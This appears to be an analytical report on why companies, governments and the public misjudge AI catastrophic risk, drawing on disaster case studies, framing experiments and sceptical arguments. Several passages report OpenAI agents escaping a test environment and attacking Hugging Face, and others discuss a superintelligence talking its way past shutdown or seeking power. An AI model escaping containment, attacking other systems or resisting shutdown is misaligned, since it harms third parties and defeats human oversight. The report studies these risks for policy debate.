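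*Making Sense of the Death Race* reports that engineers now often say China will build the technology if they don't, although this is not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. It argues that a developer who feared both outcomes would at least bring up an international treaty to end the race. If she never does, the race may be a justification she found afterwards, which would make it motivated reasoning.

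### How organisations lose warnings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings sealing the joint had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to such rings since the second shuttle flight in 1981. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and let the next shuttle fly. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA's managers objected, and the company's own managers overruled the engineers.

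After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and its contractor had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal because earlier damage had done no harm. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision followed the rules and went only a little further than the one before. In her account, tight budgets and schedules influenced these decisions by shaping what seemed reasonable to everyone. She rejected the usual story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

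Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. The chance of that was 79% (0.99^24) if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3, which is almost no evidence when the two estimates differ a thousandfold. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

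A company that has released several AI models without a disaster has little evidence that the next one will be safe. That evidence may be even weaker if the next model is more capable than the ones already tested, just as *Challenger* launched on a colder day than any earlier shuttle.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the lessons of such disasters to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They argue that people inside the organisations usually knew about the danger, but social, political and economic pressures stopped anyone acting on it. Their clearest example of bad news being lost is Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest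 rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies. They say these companies reward staff for releases and growth, give safety reviewers no power to veto a launch, pass research on harms through lawyers and publicists, and treat good benchmark scores as evidence that a whole system is safe. They add that talk of an AI race helps to justify the hurry. Kroll and colleagues mostly assert these parallels rather than measure them, and they have weaker evidence about AI companies than about the disasters. Choosing cases that ended in disaster also makes ignoring a warning look more dangerous than it is, because nobody investigates the many organisations that ignored one and came to no harm.

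They also reject talk of existential risk from AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in particular systems. Using their work to explain how a company might overlook an extinction risk therefore goes further than they would. But if a company filters out bad news about a biased medical algorithm, it is not obvious how bad news about a worse risk would get through.

A whole profession can also get used to a danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI researchers with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. AI researchers discuss estimates of catastrophe of 10% or more, which is at least 10,000 times higher. The AI estimates are much less reliable, because bridge engineers have thousands of earlier bridges to learn from, but that is hardly a reason to worry less.

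### Why governments may wait

Governments are subject to all of these pressures. Politicians also face elections, and voters find it hard to reward them for preventing a disaster. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra showed in 2009, using American data on natural disasters, that voters rewarded the president's party for spending money on relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A president may therefore neglect flood defences despite understanding the risk of floods. With AI, too, the benefits of moving fast are immediate and visible, while the risks are delayed and hard to blame on anyone, as the entrepreneur Marcelo Lorenzetti told TechTarget.

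Companies also spend money on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict rules on AI. Such a fund can change how politicians vote without changing what they believe, but lobbyists can affect beliefs too. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that busy offices can't do. If so, the side with more money can give a legislature more information, all of which may be true.

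The industry does not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although many technology investors and companies had supported the ban.

Reliance on developers for information may be harder to overcome than lobbying, because developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the 737 MAX, pilots did not learn of the key differences, and fatal crashes followed. Regulators could make this mistake without being corrupt or careless about safety, because they depended on a company under commercial pressure for the facts.

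A 2026 US executive order improved the government's access to information by providing for access to advanced AI models before their release, but it left the government dependent on the companies because that access is voluntary. According to TechTarget, the Trump administration issued the order after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed. This timing also counts against the view that governments act only after a disaster.

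The people who make decisions about AI may also bear less of the risk than everyone else. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On current trends, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from 18 of them. The survey's definition of catastrophe included economic losses above $100 billion, a threshold Hurricane Katrina exceeded, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of extinction. The experts assigned the main responsibility for reducing the risks to developers, regulators and standards bodies, but thought the general public was most likely to suffer the consequences. Decision-makers who would suffer less of the harm have reason to accept too much risk, even if they estimate it accurately.

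### Whether the incentives grow stronger as AI improves

Some strategies rely on people judging AI better as it becomes more capable. These may not work if incentives to misjudge it grow too. The stakes have risen, as the companies' revenue shows. It is less clear whether higher stakes worsen judgement, and the answer differs for each of the five mechanisms.

A company with more revenue has more to gain from hiding a danger, but regulators, journalists and competitors also watch it more closely, and it loses more if a lie is exposed. There is little evidence on whether larger stakes increase motivated reasoning. In the bargaining experiments, the bias appeared when the stakes were a few dollars or part of a grade, and the results seemed similar with either. In another study that Stark and Milyavsky cite, a reward of €100 for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias. Perhaps having a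 side at all produces most of the bias, in which case a tenfold rise in share prices may add little. The corrective exercise failed with practising lawyers, which suggests that greater investment makes the bias harder to correct, but that is one result with several possible explanations.

The unilateralist's curse grows worse if more companies become able to build dangerous systems. If each developer has a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong rises from 67% with five developers to 89% with ten. Better evidence could offset this. If experience with more capable systems cut each developer's chance of error to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong would fall to 65%. It would be lower still if advanced systems became so expensive that only two companies could afford to build them.

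In Grace's game, racing becomes more tempting when the players think the prize is growing faster than the danger, and they should become more willing to hold back together if they come to think the danger is growing faster. A larger prize does not by itself make racing more attractive. When the wealth at stake and the cost of destruction are both ten units, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Raising both to 100 units moves that threshold only to 49.5%.

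Normalisation of deviance may be the mechanism that most clearly strengthens with time, because every release that goes well makes the next shortcut look safer. An accident can interrupt it, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. But NASA's history suggests that the effect of an accident may wear off. After the *Challenger* accident, the agency redesigned the boosters and reformed its safety organisation. In 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem.

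### Reasons developers have to be careful

People who doubt that incentives make AI companies reckless argue that the companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. Courts could make them pay for the harm, customers would leave, and the executives and their families would die along with everyone else if AI caused human extinction.

These reasons probably work well against moderate, visible harms. But liability weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Boeing had as much reason as any company to avoid crashes, yet it cut back the safety work that might have prevented the two 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people and cost it more than $20 billion. The company as a whole lost heavily, but the managers under pressure to finish the aircraft on time did not expect a crash.

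The wish to survive has a similar weakness, because it protects only people who recognise the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race* lists inventors who harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian pioneer of rocketry, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the petrol additive that he insisted was safe. Both had a motive to be careful. The list can't show how common such mistakes are, but it refutes the claim that nobody would build something that might kill him.

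Some developers have also warned about AI when it seemed against their commercial interest to do so. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against a proposed ban on state regulation of AI, although the ban would have made things easier for his company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These actions are hard to explain if companies say only what serves their commercial interest, unless the warnings serve it in less obvious ways, for instance as publicity or by leading to rules that burden competitors more.

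Grace's game offers another explanation. A developer who would hold back if her rivals did, but expects them to build, has good reason both to race and to ask for rules that bind everyone. Her warnings and her conduct look contradictory from outside, but both follow from the same estimate of the risk. Rules that apply only to her would leave her worse off, so opposing them would not show that she was insincere. Her response to a rule that also binds her rivals is better evidence of whether she is sincere.

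## The view that framing decides which dangers are seen

People can read the same report about a powerful new AI model and disagree about what kind of problem it is. A general may see a weapon that a rival country will soon have, while a safety researcher sees a machine that people may be unable to control. Which danger they notice may depend on framing, or how someone presents the report to them. If framing explains much of what people think about AI risk, the first person to describe the issue may influence them more than the person who knows most about it.

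### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain rescue. A second group read that 400 people would die under one programme. The other programme had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same as letting 400 die.

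If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. That inconsistency is an error whichever programme is better, because both wordings described the same programmes. An official would make the same error about AI if she approved a system described as having a 95% chance of staying under human control but rejected one described as having a 5% chance of escaping it.

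Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size. In the same year, David Mandel found that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Some of the students may therefore have reasonably understood the two wordings to describe different outcomes.

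### Different facts about the same thing

Politicians and campaigners usually frame an issue by choosing which facts to talk about, rather than by restating the same facts in different words. Political scientists call this emphasis framing. In 1997 Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report stressed free speech and the other the risk of disorder. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold its rally.

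These students did not contradict themselves, because free speech and public order both matter, and a report about one can remind a viewer of something she had overlooked. Likewise, if someone hears about AI and jobs and then worries about jobs, her judgement is at fault only if she treats what she heard as complete when she could easily have learned the rest. Experiments may exaggerate the power of emphasis, because participants usually hear only one side. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who heard both sides' frames tended to choose the position that fitted their own values.

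### A race to win or a danger to share

Politicians in Washington often describe AI as a race between the United States and China. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of this story as well as those of an actual race. They worried that the story could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues have since traced how American companies used the story. A Transformer article based on their work, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests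 would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style regulation.

Seeing AI as a race changes what people conclude from evidence that it is improving. Suppose a company releases a model far more capable than anyone expected. Someone who sees AI as a shared danger will ask whether anybody can control the model, and may want developers to slow down. Someone who sees AI as a race will ask who built it. If her own country did, she will think it must protect its lead, and if the rival did, she will think her country must catch up. Either way, she wants to go faster, so no discovery about AI's abilities can persuade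 her to slow down.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. According to Transformer, the White House adviser David Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the AI race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

Framing AI as a race also leaves out the possibility that nobody wins. Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war or build something that no country controls. In Grace's arms-race game, a player who ignores the chance of destruction should build regardless of what the rival does. Some people do see both dangers. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that Washington and Beijing both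 understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Whether the frame is accurate depends on which race people mean. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, though they accept that it could include a race in military AI. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its government has not gathered computing power to build either. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a published plan is weak evidence of what a government would do in secret, and some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Transformer is also not a neutral observer, because its main funder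 is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks.

Transformer warns that the story of a race could also become self-fulfilling. If American officials speed up because they expect China to race, Chinese officials have more reason to speed up too. A participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the opening of the US plan, which announced a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. Another objection, made in essays published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026), is that the race frame obscures the political and economic forces that influence AI.

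It is less clear that talk of a race changes what ordinary people want. In a 2018 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, neither a nationalist message nor a message about AI's threat to all of humanity had a detectable effect on views about military AI or cooperation with China. Information about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. Officials may also draw opposite conclusions from the same frame. President Biden's officials tried to win the race by keeping advanced chips from China, while Sacks argued that America wins if the world, including China, uses American chips.

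### Extinction or harms near at hand

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to talk about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, recommends talking about jobs and children instead. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public behind rules that would reduce both catastrophic and everyday risks.

In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

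This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how far any of them changed people's minds, because there was no comparison group and nobody recorded opinions before and after. The messages about jobs could have come first and the existential-risk messages last whether all 18 messages persuaded people or none did. The order also depended on wording. One message, about an AI therapist who made a user doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the whole mental-health theme. Without it, people would have picked that theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

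Existential risk was generally the weakest of the six themes. The paper's abstract describes this as true of every demographic group, but the theme came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better overall than those about existential risk, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests a psychological explanation: reminders of death make people defensive. Its authors acknowledge that they have not tested this for AI, and in 2022 Klein and colleagues failed to reproduce a classic result of the underlying theory in a large study. The paper has more direct evidence about attention. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare after well-known researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported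 on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned, because a message can raise concern and still rank below one about the reader's job. Other critics want less talk of extinction because they think it misdirects governments. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up taskforces on hypothetical future systems while protections for workers fall behind. The campaigners also want to emphasize present harms, but for nearly the opposite reason. They hope that anger about those harms will help prevent future ones.

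### "Science fiction" and "hype"

Some labels give people an excuse not to examine a claim. Calling a warning science fiction describes what it resembles, and calling it hype is usually a comment on the speaker's motives, but neither shows that the warning is false. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes one faction in the AI debate as concerned with far-future risks "that sound like science fiction", which is a fair description of how they sound but not a reason to think them unlikely.

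Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". The scenario is an invented story, but it also contains checkable forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scores for its 2025 forecasts are a more useful criticism than the label, because they show how far off those forecasts were.

A charge of hype can also rest on an argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that the term "artificial intelligence" encourages people to see humanlike qualities in algorithms, and so to mistake impressive performance on some tasks for a step towards general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a "normal technology" is also an argument that evidence could weaken. A simple way to tell an argument from a label is to ask the critic what evidence would change his mind.

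Events can weaken a label such as "fearmongering". Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants registered their reactions while listening to messages about AI. In July 2026, a script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, a new script described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed real.

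The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, which may explain part of the difference. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. Films that make a warning easy to dismiss can apparently also help people understand it once they believe it.

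### What happens when researchers assign the frame

The largest recent experiment was about jobs rather than catastrophe. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

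| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the statements changed the reasons people gave more than how many wanted action. All three, including the optimistic one, also slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, redistribution and education, although some of these effects were barely distinguishable from chance. Perhaps reading about the subject is enough to make people want action.

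None of the statements made participants clearly more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because each shifted the views of people who had initially disagreed with it. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said little about AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters.

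Their review of other research shows that the supposed cause of a harm matters too. Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that job losses from offshoring increased support for candidates who promise to protect workers, but losses from automation and AI did not increase it in the same way. A worker loses the same wage in both cases, but offshoring may be easier to blame on someone.

Experiments on catastrophic risk have had mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern, but the texts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had no clear effect on experts. An experiment with 1,200 Americans found that a fearful message about existential risk made people see the risk as greater than any other message did, but a hopeful one did more to increase support for regulation and also made people think that regulation would work.

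### Whether party identity sorts opinion

Once people associate a view with a political party, they may adopt or reject it for that reason, whatever the evidence. American opinion on AI had not split by party by the middle of 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Sampling error alone could produce the five-point gap between the parties. The institute campaigns for AI safety and asked people to agree or disagree, which tends to inflate agreement, but this should affect both parties.

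Polls show some signs of partisan sorting on questions about government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This gap probably reflects trust in the Republican president more than views of AI. The conservatives in Engagious's research were wary of "more regulation" but accepted specific measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

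European opinion doesn't simply follow party lines either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought the EU's existing regulation was appropriate. But ideology and emotion seemed to matter more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk.

Such agreement can disappear quickly, as it did on climate change. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found that in the late 1990s nearly half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so but only about four in ten Republicans, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger. Politicians and commentators had taken opposite sides in the meantime. Something similar could happen with AI if Republican voters follow Trump, who said in September 2026 that a smart president is all that is needed to control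 it. The institute's June survey was too early to show whether they will.

### Winning support and improving judgement

Experiments on framing mostly test which messages get people to act. They don't show whether people judge the danger better afterwards. A message about children may win broad support for age limits on chatbots, but those limits would do nothing about a model that can attack computer networks. A vivid message about rogue machines could also distract voters from a more likely harm.

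*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that mobilising people against everyday harms can still help, because the same laws may cover several dangers. Independent audits, tests before release and protection for whistleblowers could begin as a response to suicides linked to chatbots and later help to prevent a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that the effort might stop at parental controls. A test of how a chatbot talks to an unhappy teenager will not detect whether it can escape from a secure computer, so the law would also have to give inspectors the power to run other tests.

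Voters can support a sensible policy without sharing the fear behind it. Engagious's first groups supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This is good news for someone who wants only to pass those measures, but voters who support a rule without understanding the danger may not notice when a government weakens its most important part.

Researchers could test judgement directly by varying the frame and the strength of the evidence. Some participants would read about a well-documented AI failure and others about a dubious rumour, with each story framed as a race, a shared danger or a threat to jobs. A frame that improved judgement would make people respond more to the strong evidence than to the weak. If it raised concern equally in both cases, it would only be making people more anxious.

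### When one event supports several readings

As AI improves, "it doesn't work" becomes harder to believe, but people may keep their competing frames about whether AI is safe or dangerous. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance that AI will disappoint, 30% that it will become powerful and safe, and 30% that it will become powerful and dangerous. She then sees a remarkable new model and concludes that AI will not disappoint. If she learns nothing else, the other two possibilities rise to 50% each. She is now both more hopeful and more worried, and which of the two she talks about may depend on the frame she already uses.

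She needs evidence about how AI behaves, not only about what it can do, to tell the two possibilities apart. The attack on Hugging Face provided some, because agents did something their makers had not authorised. If she thinks such an event is twice as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, her estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous should rise from 50% to 67%. This may be why the incident persuaded Engagious's conservatives when the chief executives' warnings had not.

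But people can interpret even a clear warning as part of a race with China. An official may conclude that if American agents can break into a company by accident, Chinese agents will soon do it on purpose. Sacks took DeepSeek's R1 as a reason to remove rules at home, while Amodei argued that it made export controls on chips more important. However, people who worry about China do not always want to speed up. Some conservative men in Engagious's groups feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

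## The view that the same causes make people overestimate the risk

Sceptics use ignorance, bias, incentives and framing to explain why some people worry about AI risk, just as worried people often use them to explain why others stay calm. People may remember a scenario only because it is vivid, a researcher may like to believe that humanity's survival depends on her work, and a company may find that a frightening product also sounds impressive. If the sceptics are right, people should grow calmer as they learn more about AI, which is the opposite of what many campaigners expect.

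### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the world over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

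Their case rests on the steps between a technical advance and its effects. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products well, and organisations and laws have to change before the whole economy benefits. Each step can only happen so fast, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

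Some figures on AI use support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. But the leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, so some customers were adopting AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it is much easier for a hospital to buy an AI product than to reorganise around it.

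They also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far it can change the world around it. People often combine the two in the word "intelligence". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that "superintelligence" is a slippery concept and that it helps to think about capability and power instead. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no power. People decide whether a system may spend money or run machinery, so a company can give a very capable system little power. On this view, someone who fears for humanity because of a jump in test scores has mistaken capability for power.

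If they are right, alarm also does harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare limits on the spread of AI with the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Those rules took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and they worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best systems within months. A government that seriously tried to contain dangerous abilities would therefore have to license models and restrict what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

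### What they have since clarified

Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never argued that AI would stop improving. They expected even rapid progress to have slow effects, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would test their view. They asked how good people's earlier evidence had been if one product could change their minds about the future of AI. Carlsmith has much the same worry about predictable updating, but he applies it to people who become more frightened.

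Narayanan and Kapoor also withdrew an accusation of bias. They had attributed many people's feeling that AI is arriving far faster than the internet did to a habit of seeing the present change as bigger than changes they have already got used to. They now think that the habit explains only a small part of the feeling, and that the feeling also has a real cause. In the 1990s people heard about the internet years before they could afford it, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each user has to decide straight away whether to adopt it. They still consider the feeling poor evidence that AI is changing how people work.

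Two other clarifications matter more for catastrophic risk. In May 2026 they stressed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will cause sudden mass unemployment, but not that someone could use it to build a biological weapon.

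The last clarification concerns AI that improves itself. In 2025 they argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system lie outside it. They added in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, said the framework was correct "unless and until" such a break occurred.

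Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument about the economy and a weaker one about catastrophe. They say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer had adopted them. If such a test counts as deployment, the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor want for products have to start inside the laboratory, where outsiders can see least.

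*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted in 2026, makes the simpler objection that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies. The view that AI is normal technology may also be impossible to refute if its defenders can call both fast and slow adoption normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that could prove wrong, for instance that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

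### Whether people would get the chance to stop it

Other sceptics look at how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would have many opportunities to intervene. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have good reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. Automating everything from mines to chip factories would take a long time, and people could reconsider at each stage.

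They also compared the case for treating extinction risk as a global priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a minute chance of hell, an infinite harm, outweighs everything else. They pointed out that governments sensibly spend little on asteroid defence because a large impact is improbable. This comparison works only if an AI catastrophe is improbable too. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about one in a million. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for AI, which is 50,000 times higher. The researchers may be wrong, but a 5% risk would matter even if the harm were finite.

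*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophical analysis that also questioned the distraction argument, accepts that there are opportunities to intervene before a superintelligence exists, and cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause as an attempt to use one. It doubts the opportunities that would come afterwards because a superintelligence, by the usual definition, would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might obtain resources or talk its way past a shutdown. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

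The paper also examines the claim that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice, so fixing those failings would be enough. If every disaster counts as a human failing once traced back far enough, the claim is true but useless, because researchers would still have to study the disasters to learn which failings to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the paper's definition lets capability turn into power without explaining how. That objection is fair for a system confined to a well-guarded computer, but less convincing for one that a thousand companies have already given access to their email and bank accounts because it was useful. Opportunities to intervene also help only if people recognise them in time, and the dispute is about whether they would.

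### Vivid scenarios and borrowed numbers

Dramatic stories about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, get more attention than dull ones. According to Quartz, researchers who expect neither paradise nor ruin are rarely heard because their views lack "the dramatic appeal of salvation or extinction". Newspaper readers may then conclude that experts are either ecstatic or terrified about AI.

Detail can make a story more believable while making it less likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the second group's average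 estimate was higher, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%.

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence, so readers may find its ending more plausible than they would if they had read the bare claim. But the exact story doesn't have to come true for the ending to. Breaking a danger into steps can also make it look too small. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities:

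| Step, assuming that the earlier ones happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| The relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

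The product is about 5%. It would be 1.6% if every figure were ten percentage points lower, and about 13% if each were ten points higher, with the last at 100%. Small errors in the same direction at each step, whether too low or too high, can therefore make the final estimate wrong by a large factor.

People also make estimates that are too close to numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked participants what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Similarly, people who have read that famous researchers put p(doom) at 10% may find it hard to answer 0.01%, even if the researchers had little basis for their figure.

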